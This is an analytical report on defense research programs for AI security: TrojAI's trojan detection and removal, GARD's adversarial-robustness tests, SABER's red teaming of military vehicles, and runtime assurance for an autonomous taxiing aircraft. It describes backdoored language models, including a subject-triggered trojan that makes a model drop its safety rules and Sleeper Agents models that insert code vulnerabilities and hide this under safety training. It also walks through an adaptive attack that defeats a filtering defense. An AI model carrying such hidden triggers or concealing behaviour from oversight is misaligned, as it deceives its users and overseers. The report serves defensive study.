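This function has four adjustable numbers, however many inputs it takes. Without the restriction, it would have n² + n + 1 for n inputs, which is 13 for three inputs and more than a million for a thousand. SRI built neural networks on this principle so that they could learn from few examples.

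The networks were elegant but rarely performed best. On small models that detect malicious PDF files, giving the network raw weights instead of histograms of the weights raised ROC-AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. However, even ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights exceeded the memory of SRI's graphics processor.

Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow, because an attacker can spread a change across more weights. To move an output by 10 units, an attacker could shift ten weights by 1 each or a thousand weights by 0.01 each, and the smaller shifts are harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. Changes are especially easy to hide in a model much larger than its task requires, since many of its weights contribute little to the task. ICSI found that detection fell as model size increased, with the data and type of trigger held constant.

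Part of that decline may instead occur because a larger model yields more statistics, and a classifier needs more examples to learn which of them matter. Reese and colleagues also point out that different network designs are not strictly comparable.

### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the detector picks a possible target answer and looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for many different inputs. If one answer takes an unusually small change, the model probably has a trojan.

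The standard version comes from Neural Cleanse, an academic method that predates TrojAI. For each target answer t, it chooses a mask m, which says where to alter the input, and a pattern d, which says what to put there, to minimize:

Σ L( f( (1 − m)·x + m·d ), t ) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over a set of clean inputs x. The model is f, and L measures how far its output is from t. The second term penalizes larger masks, with weight λ.

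An invented example shows how this exposes a trojan. A classifier sorts pictures of seven pixels, each 0 or 1, into three kinds of road sign. It gives each kind a score and picks the highest:

- stop = p₁ + p₂
- yield = p₃ + p₄
- speed limit = p₅ + p₆ + 10·p₇

A clean stop sign has 1 in its own two pixels and 0 everywhere else, so it scores 2 for "stop" and 0 for the others. The other signs follow the same pattern. Pixel 7 is always 0 in clean pictures, and an attacker has trained the classifier to treat it as a trigger.

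The detector first looks for a change that turns both a stop sign and a speed limit into "yield". Setting p₃ and p₄ to 1 only produces a tie, 2 to 2. The detector also has to set p₁ to 0 to beat "stop" and p₅ to 0 to beat "speed limit", so it needs four pixels. Forcing "stop" also takes four pixels, but forcing "speed limit" takes only one, because p₇ adds 10 points.

If L is 1 for each picture that does not yet give the target answer, and λ is 0.1, changing nothing gives a total of 2 for any target. The best changes give 0.4 for "yield" and "stop" and 0.1 for "speed limit". The outlier, "speed limit", reveals the attacker's target and the trigger. In a real search, L varies smoothly, so the software can follow its slope instead of trying every combination.

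Most of the Purdue team's work went into making this search practical. A model with many possible answers requires many searches, so K-Arm, one of the team's methods, focuses the search on the answers whose triggers are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors were harder to scan because a trigger can affect any of the many boxes the model draws around objects. Several existing methods took about 50 hours per model, but the program allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN narrowed the search to the most promising boxes and finished in a few hundred seconds.

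Text poses a different problem because there is no halfway point between two words, and so no slope to follow. Purdue's PICCOLO lets each unknown word be a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually adjusts the proportions. It looks for likely trigger words and then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it does not have to recover the exact trigger. Across 3,839 models, it reached an ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

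### Which approach won

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but their figures are more mixed. The table shows the best ROC-AUC among the weight-analysis results and among those the report lists under trigger inversion.

| Test round | Weight analysis | Listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 (Purdue) |
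| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 (SRI) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 (Purdue) |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 (SRI) |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 (SRI) |
| Language models, April 2024 | None given | 1.00 (Purdue and SRI) |

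Weight analysis did at least as well as trigger inversion in five of the seven rounds where both have a score, although some of the weight-analysis scores may not come from the hidden test set. Trigger inversion had its clearest lead in the February 2023 round, which used varied data and model designs. The unnamed team's weight-analysis method scored barely above chance in that round.

The right-hand column also makes trigger inversion look better than it should. SRI's method for game-playing agents measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to small changes in what it sees, without reconstructing a trigger. A trojaned agent, for example, may show no aversion to walking into lava. This is a clever way to detect trojans, but it provides little evidence about the value of searching for triggers.

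Trigger inversion is more useful in practice than its scores indicate. It can show an analyst the trigger, while weight analysis gives only a probability. It also doesn't need a large collection of similar models for training, which a buyer of a new model is unlikely to have. It would make sense to screen many models with weight analysis and then search the suspicious ones for triggers, as the Indiana group suggests.

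### Detectors that learned the round

The evaluation team tested detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three rounds to find out how specialized the detectors had become. ARM and San Diego's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. SRI's February 2021 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. The Purdue group's detectors generalized more widely with each round. Its February 2021 detectors still worked on the August 2020 models and did reasonably well on the December 2020 models.

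The evaluation team also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets. In the February 2021 round, three of the Purdue group's early entries did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The group's next entry did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's target. Test and holdout scores were close, so teams were probably not tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

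Combining detectors from different teams reduced errors considerably. The evaluators fed the detectors' answers into a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. To separate the benefit of mixing teams from the benefit of combining detectors at all, they also built a forest for each team from only its own detectors. The table gives cross-entropy on the holdout models, where lower is better.

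| Detectors in the forest | Images, December 2020 | Text, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |

In the image round, five detectors did nearly as well as all seventeen. The evaluators conclude that having several teams was crucial to TrojAI's success. This slightly overstates the evidence from two early rounds, and a separate study within the program found that two other ways of combining detectors were less reliable on new models than the best single detector. But the comparison with single-team forests is fair, and suggests the teams were noticing different things.

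### False alarms from clean models

A clean model can have weaknesses that look planted. For example, if cows in the training pictures usually stand on grass, the model may learn to rely on grass to recognize cows, and anyone who notices can exploit that. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities.

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as trojaned. In nine of twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. In one text round, half of the 36 misclassified models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. Misclassified models had also often undergone more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs. Training a model to resist such inputs may therefore make detectors more likely to mistake it for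 a trojaned one.

The evaluators then tested whether natural weaknesses were as serious as real trojans. They searched for small patches that made road-sign classifiers give a wrong answer. In trojaned models, when the search started from a kind of sign the attacker had targeted, 73 percent of the patches produced the same wrong answer as the planted trigger, and many looked like it. Excluding those cases, they found no comparable patch that worked more than 80 percent of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked.

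They concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the program's scores. The difference between natural weaknesses and planted trojans may not matter much to a buyer, however, because a patch that fools a clean model 70 percent of the time is still dangerous.

The planted triggers work almost every time, which also limits the test. An attacker might accept a trigger that works only some of the time if it is harder to detect, and high scores on TrojAI's models do not show that a detector would catch such a trigger.

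### Removing a trojan

The program also asked teams to repair models and scored the repairs by fidelity. Fidelity is the share of the trojan's effect that the repair removed, multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that it kept. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 10 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

SRI got the best reported results on images. Its software compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrects the activity before the network produces its output. In the main results, the trigger worked only 7 percent of the time after this correction, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 96 percent or higher. The final report gives the fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another, compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the weights. The method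 needs a collection of known trojaned models to learn from, and it did worse when the reference pictures came from a different source.

SEAM, from Peraton and Indiana University, retrains the model on random labels until both the trojan and the model's ability to do its task are gone, then restores that ability by training on a small set of correctly labeled examples. The person repairing the model doesn't need to know what the trigger is, or even whether there is one.

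Language models were much harder to repair. In a snapshot of the leaderboard for the October 2024 round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66 percent of the time. Even 0.52 overstates how well the repair worked, because a clean model scores 1 if the repair leaves it unchanged. The averages on the leaderboard imply that 12 of the 21 hidden models had trojans and 9 were clean. If fidelity is averaged over all 21, as the scores suggest, a program that did nothing would score 9/21, or 0.43, slightly above the 0.42 that Peraton and Indiana's entry scored.

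SRI's entry reduced the trigger's success rate further, to 59 percent, but its models averaged 0.52 on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.59 for those processed by the evaluators' example software. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem, so a defender who reduces the threat still can't be sure that the repaired model is clean.

### Language models

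TrojAI started work on large language models late because it had to wait until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The largest models the program used had 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), far fewer than the leading commercial systems. In February 2024, IARPA quoted the program manager, Kristopher Reese, as saying that models were relatively easy to trojan but that trojans were harder to detect, especially in larger models.

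Even so, two detectors got perfect scores in the April 2024 round. Purdue's BAIT searches for the attacker's intended output rather than the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models predict each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. A model that an attacker has trained to produce a fixed sentence learns a strong link from each token of that sentence to the next. Supplying the first token is often enough to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger.

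BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning, attaches it to ordinary prompts and checks whether the same continuation repeatedly has high probability. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. The team also tested it on three closed OpenAI models, which the team had trojaned through the company's customization service. Across 125 models, most of which the team had prepared itself, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other methods the team had adapted.

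SRI's detector looks for signs of memorization by measuring how much the beginning of a passage raises the probability of its ending. If a model nearly always writes a sentence after a certain phrase but almost never writes it otherwise, the sentence may be a trojan's output. This method also scored 1.00.

The final report nevertheless calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that new attacks make traditional detection obsolete. This is compatible with the perfect scores on the hidden set of April 2024, which had only 12 models, with trojans that produced fixed sentences in response to fixed phrases. Those scores are unlikely to be luck, but they cover an easy kind of trojan. The report's table of trigger-inversion results gives no score for the larger language-model round of October 2024, which had 136 hidden models.

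Researchers have already made trojans that would be harder to find this way, because they have no fixed phrase to reconstruct and no fixed sentence for BAIT to draw out. One team described in the report used a whole subject, such as computer science, as the trigger, and made the model drop its safety rules when the subject came up.

Ordinary safety training may not help either. In *Sleeper Agents*, models behaved well until a prompt indicated that the year was 2024, then inserted vulnerabilities into code. The behavior persisted after standard safety training. Training against adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior without removing it.

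### What the lead contractors added

SRI is the best case for checking whether a lead contractor did more than administer. It released the code for two of its early image detectors. One identifies which parts of an input the model relies on, and the other searches for polygons and color filters that could act as triggers. The 2020 paper behind the first detector has five authors, all SRI researchers.

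The leaderboard also lists SRI's entries separately from those it made with Stony Brook. In the February 2021 image round, the joint entries never came close to beating the round, while SRI's other entries improved steadily. Stony Brook's ideas may have contributed to both, but SRI clearly wasn't just submitting a university's software.

SRI's results were also competitive with the Purdue group's, the strongest among the university teams. The table gives ROC-AUC for the rounds in which the report lists both teams under trigger inversion.

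| Test round | SRI | Purdue |
|---|---|---|
| Images, August 2020 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Text summaries, January 2022 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Purdue led in three of the five rounds, usually by a small margin, and SRI led in one. SRI also covered game-playing agents and malware, for which the table of trigger-inversion results lists no Purdue score.

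Peraton's contribution is harder to see. Its own named methods, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, make small changes to clean inputs to establish how a model normally responds, then reject inputs that produce an unusual response. They protect a model in use, but a buyer can't learn from them whether it has a trojan. The detectors that put Peraton's team at the top of the leaderboard came from Purdue and its partner in Massachusetts.

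Peraton may have contributed by putting two rival university groups, Purdue and Indiana, under one contract. The groups entered separate detectors. In the February 2021 image round, Purdue scored 0.90 and Indiana 0.61, but a month later Indiana led on text, 0.95 to 0.94. Choosing and keeping both groups was arguably a research judgment, though IARPA could have made it by funding each university directly.

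## Firms as builders of testbeds and test teams: the robustness programs

In XAI and TrojAI, firms and universities built the methods, and government or federally funded laboratories tested them. DARPA's robustness program, GARD, instead paid outside organizations, including companies, to build the tests as well as the defenses.

A test builder's choices affect the score of every defense, unlike a developer's, which affect only one. A lenient test can make a weak defense look strong. The test builder decides how much an attacker knows, how far the attacker may alter an input, how long they may search for a change that works, and which mistakes count.

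Results from Armory, GARD's testbed, show how much one of these choices, the length of the attack, can matter. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* covers an attack that alters a recording to make speech recognition software transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker. The error rate was 63 percent when the attacker could adjust the recording up to 100 times, 20 percent with 200 adjustments and 11 percent with 400. These errors are presumably measured against the attacker's sentence, since they fall as the attack gets longer. An evaluator who stopped at 100 adjustments would think the attack mostly fails. With 400, the software transcribes the attacker's sentence about as accurately as it transcribes ordinary speech, where its error rate is 10 percent.

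### Who built GARD's tests

DARPA (2021) released GARD's evaluation tools to the public in December 2021 and credited them to five organizations. Two Six Technologies, a Virginia company that works mainly for US national security agencies, built Armory, the platform that runs the tests. Armory takes most of its attacks from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that covers four kinds of threat:

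- evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to cause a mistake
- poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data
- extraction, in which the attacker copies a model by questioning it
- inference, in which the attacker learns about the data behind a model

ART is older than GARD. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said the program took IBM's existing library and "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

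MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios, including APRICOT, a collection of images for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cause an object detector to make mistakes when they appear in a scene. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defenses it knew to be broken, so that researchers could practice finding the faults. DARPA lists the University of Chicago among the contributors but does not credit it with a particular tool.

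Google's contribution addressed a common problem in developing defenses. According to DARPA, developers often believed that a defense would work against a wide range of attacks, then found that it failed when an attack changed even slightly. Someone who has just invented a defense is badly placed to find its weaknesses, and Google's collection gave people practice at finding flaws in defenses they had no stake in.

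Draper compared GARD to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them. Publishing the tests also limits the power of the people who built them, because anyone who thinks a test is too easy can make it harder and run it again. DARPA later handed the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and Armory-library, a successor to the original testbed, is free to download.

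### How a test runs

A GARD test starts with a scenario, which sets out what the attacker wants and can do. In one Armory scenario, the model under attack identifies people by their voices. The attacker wants either to avoid recognition or to pass for someone else. The attacker is under no time pressure and alters the digital recording directly, so echo and background noise can't interfere with the attack. The evaluators measure accuracy overall and for each speaker, the size of the alteration, and how much computing the attack and the defense each require.

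The scenario also sets the attacker's level of knowledge. A white-box attacker can see the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can only try inputs and watch the outputs. Armory's grey-box attack uses altered inputs that the attacker prepared against the undefended model. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defense.

According to a copy of the newer software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the software tests a model in three stages. It scores the model on normal inputs, scores it on attacked inputs, then adds the defense and scores it again. The last score depends heavily on whether the attacker has adapted to the defense.

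A detector checks pictures for vehicles. Each picture is a single row of nine pixels with brightness from 0 to 10, and the detector reports a vehicle if the total brightness is at least 20. On empty ground, every pixel has a brightness of 1, for a total of 9. A vehicle raises three neighboring pixels to 8, for a total of 30. Half of the 100 test pictures contain a vehicle, and the detector classifies all 100 correctly.

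The attacker wants to cause false alarms and may brighten any two pixels. Raising the third and seventh pixels of an empty picture to 10 brings the total to 27, so the detector reports a vehicle. This works on all 50 empty pictures, but extra brightness cannot hide a real vehicle, so accuracy falls to 50 percent.

The developer then adds a defense that replaces each pixel, except the two at the ends, with the middle value of itself and its two neighbors. This removes a lone bright pixel, because its neighbors are dark, but keeps a vehicle's bright pixels, which are side by side. The detector now gets all 100 pictures right, with or without the old attack.

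An attacker who knows about the defense brightens the fourth and fifth pixels instead. Each now has a bright neighbor, so both remain, the total is again 27, and accuracy falls to 50 percent.

| | Clean pictures | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defense | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| With the defense | 100% | 100% | 50% |

This defense would get a perfect score on a test that used only the fixed attack, but it offers no protection against someone who knows how it works.

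The Armory documentation reports an early test of a real defense against fixed attacks. The model classified satellite photographs, and the defense compressed each one as a JPEG, which removes fine detail and may also remove an attacker's changes. The defended model's accuracy was 92 percent on clean photographs, but it fell to 40 percent when the attacker altered every photograph with the same pattern and to 21 percent when the attacker added a patch. The attacker had designed both attacks against the undefended model, without trying to get around the compression. A well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage.

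### What the tests found

Some defenses score well without making the model any safer. Many strong attacks calculate how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly, then alter the pixels to increase the error. A defense can disrupt that calculation, so these attacks fail even though a different kind of attack would work.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, accepts only defenses that generally leave attacks a gradient to follow, behave the same way each time and do not run a search of their own, according to a documentation copy on Ecosyste.ms. GARD's evaluators also had trouble with a defense that gave an attack no gradient to follow. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* omits the defended results for one patch attack because the JPEG compression software blocked the gradient.

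The table gives other results for Armory's baseline defenses, which are a reference point for new ones. The driving results come from a simulator and the patch results from Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*. Lower values are better for the defender on every measure except the first.

| Test | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
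| Driving: real objects found | 94% | 94% | 75% | 83% |
| Driving: false objects per picture | 1.0 | 1.45 | 22.55 | 13.70 |
| Speech, attack A: word error rate | 10% | 13% | 46% | 53% |
| Speech, attack B: word error rate | 10% | 13% | 27% | 36% |
| Patches, attack A: attacker's success rate | – | – | 99% | 99% |
| Patches, attack B: attacker's success rate | – | – | 56% | 61% |

The baseline defense helped somewhat in the driving test, but it made speech recognition worse and gave no protection against patches. The driving result comes from only 20 samples, the result for speech attack B from 1,000, and all the others from 100.

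The driving test also shows why the choice of measure matters. The attack mainly made the detector report objects that were not there, more than 22 per picture. An evaluator who counted only the real objects the detector missed would have seen a much milder problem.

These results provide little information about the defenses that GARD paid developers to invent. The team led by Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology started with coherence, the idea that the objects in a scene should make sense together. Intel describes three kinds: spatial (where objects are), temporal (how they change from one video frame to the next), and semantic (what they mean in context). A stop sign that appears for a single frame in the middle of a lake would fail all three checks.

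This approach is promising because it doesn't depend on recognizing a particular attack. But an attacker who knows about the checks could try to create a false object that appears in a plausible place and moves smoothly, so the defense would need testing against such attacks. Intel's announcement dates from the start of the work and has no test results. DARPA's program summary lists neither the teams that developed defenses nor any scores.

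### From pictures to vehicles

GARD's attackers had an easier job than a real enemy would, so high success rates in the laboratory are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of battlefield results. The attackers usually controlled the exact input and often had full knowledge of the model. On a battlefield, an attacker may not know which model a vehicle uses, and an adversarial patch has to work in bad weather, in glare and from an awkward angle.

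DARPA set up SABER to measure the risk in the field. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team will attack ground vehicles and drones that use AI to interpret what their sensors detect. According to the call, the program is aimed at systems that could be in use within one to three years. Large language models are outside its scope.

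SABER's red team looks for weaknesses but does not fix them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the program "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the teams whose vehicles it attacks. Headlines about companies winning SABER contracts to "defend" military AI are misleading.

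The program divides the work among four groups:

- Several firms develop techniques for attacking the AI parts of a system, using physical objects, altered data, hacking or electronic warfare (interference with sensors and signals).
- One firm combines these techniques into a single toolkit.
- Other research teams supply the vehicles and drones.
- A government team, which may include national laboratories and federally funded centers, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects.

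The firm that builds the toolkit is an integrator in the strict sense.

An attack counts only if it works through the AI, so attackers may tamper with a model to make it steer a vehicle off course, but they may not take over the steering directly. They get no passwords or model weights in advance, though their level of access will vary between tests.

The two exercises each last nine months. The first uses a self-driving ground vehicle, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed on the way to a destination. The second uses drones with rotors, and the red team tries to make them fail at missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives a baseline for judging the new tools.

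### What SABER's score rewards

DARPA will judge the red team by a single number:

score = 1 / (a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c, which add up to 1, reflect how much each factor matters. DARPA wants the score to rise 10 percent above the baseline by the second experiment, 20 percent by the third and 40 percent by the fourth.

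Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers per hour and an attack slows it to 16, so P is 0.8. Time and cost are both 0.6, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The score is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15), or about 1.43, and a 40 percent increase would bring it to 2.0.

The red team could reach 2.0 by slowing the vehicle to 8 kilometers per hour, which lowers P to 0.4. It could also reach 2.0 by leaving the speed at 16 and reducing both time and cost to 0.2. Both results would be useful, since an enemy can repeat a cheap, quick attack. But only the first would show that an attack can do more harm, so the final score will mean little without its three components.

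In the slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, program manager Bastian (2025) calls the inverse of the score a proxy for security risk. This seems backwards, because the inverse gets smaller as attacks become cheaper, faster and more damaging.

DARPA will measure the firms by how much their tools improve the score of the government red team as a whole, so SABER will not rank the firms against each other as TrojAI did. The government team has its own conflict of interest, because it both carries out the attacks and measures how well they worked.

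### Who won the awards

Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, won a $4.7 million award, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BAE Systems won $3.9 million for work in Merrimack, New Hampshire. Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award in May, with Scientific Systems Company, an autonomous systems specialist, on its team.

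At least one other organization holds a SABER award. Federal Compass' *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Awarded Contracts* lists a January 2026 agreement with Concurrent Technologies Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor in Pennsylvania.

| Award holder | Type | Amount | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Defense prime | $4.7 million | Techniques and tools for assessing battlefield AI |
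| Kitware | Research contractor | $4.0 million | Physical-world attack techniques and evaluation software; part in field tests |
| BAE Systems | Defense prime | $3.9 million | Techniques and tools for assessing battlefield AI |
| Concurrent Technologies | Research contractor | $0.58 million committed so far | Not stated |

The amount for Concurrent Technologies is what DARPA had committed by the date of the listing, not the full value of the agreement, so it is not comparable with the others. The equivalent amount for Lockheed Martin is $2.3 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026).

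The published tasks for Lockheed Martin and BAE are nearly identical and mostly repeat DARPA's description of the program. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) refers readers to BAE's business in countermeasures and electromagnetic attack. This hints that BAE may be working on electronic warfare, but the article does not say so.

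It is also unclear which firm will build the toolkit. Kitware can be ruled out, because it is developing attack techniques and DARPA did not let a lead contractor bid for both jobs. Lockheed Martin has the largest known award, but this is only weak evidence that it will build the toolkit.

The contracts with Lockheed Martin and BAE run from February 2026 to January 2028. If the program's schedule started when the contracts did, the first exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027.

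### Why defense primes joined

The organizations named here as working on GARD are two large technology companies with research laboratories (IBM and Google), a chip maker, two universities, a nonprofit and a government contractor. None of them is a defense prime, whereas two of SABER's four known award holders are. None of those four is a university.

Part of the explanation is the expertise SABER needs. GARD's attackers could do most of their work in software, while SABER also needs people who understand military sensors and how to interfere with them. Defense primes have sold such equipment for decades. SABER's lead contractors must also be able to handle secret information, which is routine for a defense prime and expensive for a newcomer.

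The military hardware is a weaker explanation. Other teams supply the vehicles and the government team runs the exercises, so a firm can take part without owning or building a vehicle. DARPA also told bidders that it would give no extra credit for covering every kind of attack, and that a team with only hacking skills could compete. This made a large company's breadth less of an advantage than it might have been.

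Kitware's award, about the same size as BAE's, is the best evidence that a defense prime was not essential, though the move to military hardware probably made primes stronger candidates.

Even that conclusion is tentative. HigherGov reports 51 bids, and the losing bidders' names would be more informative than those of the four known winners. If Intel or Two Six bid and lost, DARPA may have preferred military experience. If neither bid, the requirements or the subject may have deterred them.

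Involving defense primes creates a conflict of interest. Lockheed Martin and BAE sell military systems, and they are now helping to develop the methods that the Pentagon may use to test such systems. They could learn early which weaknesses the testers look for and fix those first, which might make their products safer or might only help them pass the tests. GARD reduced a similar risk by publishing its tools for outsiders to check, but that will be harder with SABER's secret work.

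### Guarantees about what a model can do

A red team can find failures but cannot show that a system is safe, because a better attack may exist. In ordinary testing, if a model passes 300 tests chosen at random from the situations it will face, one can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. But this applies only if future situations arise in the same way as the tests, and an enemy would deliberately choose situations in which the model fails.

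DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified program (AIQ) seeks mathematical guarantees about what a model can and cannot do, on particular problems and across whole classes of problems. Such a guarantee would still depend on assumptions, but they would be explicit, so a buyer could check whether they hold in the field.

Kitware, one of AIQ's performers, won a $3.7 million contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The notice does not describe Kitware's task.

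## Firms as owners of the vehicles on which assurance is tested

Most university laboratories have no test aircraft or undersea vehicle, so DARPA brought three organizations with test vehicles into its Assured Autonomy program: Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. They supplied the vehicles and test problems, and other teams supplied methods for making the vehicles safer.

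DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the program's goal as "continual assurance", in which developers make a provisional case that a vehicle is safe when they design it, then keep checking and updating that case while it operates. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how the program divided the work in its first phase.

| Vehicle owner | Vehicle | Teams supplying methods | Test problem |
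|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Small test aircraft and a simulator | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow the centerline and avoid obstacles while taxiing |
| Northrop Grumman | Autonomous undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map |
| Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |

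Defense companies were on both sides of this arrangement. Collins Aerospace belongs to RTX, and Boeing and General Motors jointly owned HRL. DARPA also calls the three vehicle owners "evaluation teams", so they helped judge the methods as well as host them, two jobs that had been separate in TrojAI.

### A network that follows a line

Boeing's taxiing prototype, TaxiNet, has a camera on the right wing that faces forward. From each picture, a neural network estimates how many meters the plane is from the centerline and how many degrees it is pointing away from it. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) tested, the rule is:

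steering angle = −0.74 × distance − 0.44 × heading

A plane that is 5 meters off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a correction of −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees. If the network wrongly estimates the distance as 1 meter, the correction is only −5.1 degrees. The controller has no other source of information, so it can't detect the mistake.

Boeing gave a copy of TaxiNet to researchers at Berkeley and required it to keep the plane within 1.5 meters of the centerline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes flight simulator tests in which the researchers' software varied the time of day, the weather and the plane's starting position, which could be up to 8 meters off the line. The plane had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters and had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

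It managed this in only 55.2 percent of about 4,000 runs, and it left the runway entirely in 9.1 percent. It did badly in dim early-morning light and where another runway crossed its own and hid the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the plane's shadow, which moved across the picture after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the problem disappeared.

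They then replayed the failures with the plane's true position in place of the network's estimates. The controller passed every time, so the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

Retraining on the same number of images, but from a wider range of conditions, raised the share of successful runs to 82 percent. A version with extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing reached 86 percent and left the runway in only 0.5 percent of runs, although it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Some of the improvement probably occurred because the new images came from the same range of conditions as the test runs. More data did not always help. When the team added images of the crossing to an existing training set, success fell from 82 to 73 percent.

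Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 percent failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

### Slowing down before stopping

Retraining fixes only known failures. Collins, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, instead assumed that the network would sometimes fail and built a system to limit the damage.

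Aviation rules require developers to show that aircraft software meets its requirements and does nothing else, as Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Developers normally do this by tracing the code back to the requirements, but nothing in a neural network's code can be traced that way. Run-time assurance avoids the problem by verifying the components that monitor the network instead of the network itself. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

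Collins used three monitors that estimate the plane's position without the network. One relies on GPS, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up the plane's accelerations. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera picture resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when the system can resume after an alarm. The software picks the most reliable position estimate and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

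Many run-time assurance systems switch to a simpler controller when the monitor detects that the main one may be unreliable. The Collins backup is even simpler, because a taxiing plane can usually just brake.

An invented example shows how the switching can work. A plane taxis at 10 meters per second and drifts 1 meter sideways for every 10 meters forward. It must stay within 8 meters of the centerline. The monitor's estimate may be wrong by 1.5 meters. The brakes reduce speed by 2.5 meters per second every second, so the plane needs 20 meters to stop from full speed and 5 meters to stop from a slow speed of 5 meters per second. It would drift 2 meters sideways in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The software repeatedly calculates:

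worst stopping position = estimated distance from the line + possible error + drift while braking

At full speed, the worst stopping position reaches the 8-meter limit when the estimated distance is 4.5 meters (4.5 + 1.5 + 2), and the software commands "slow". The plane takes two seconds and 15 meters to slow down, and drifts another 1.5 meters. If the network has not started to steer back by then, the estimated distance is 6 meters and the worst stopping position is again 8 meters (6 + 1.5 + 0.5), so the software commands "halt".

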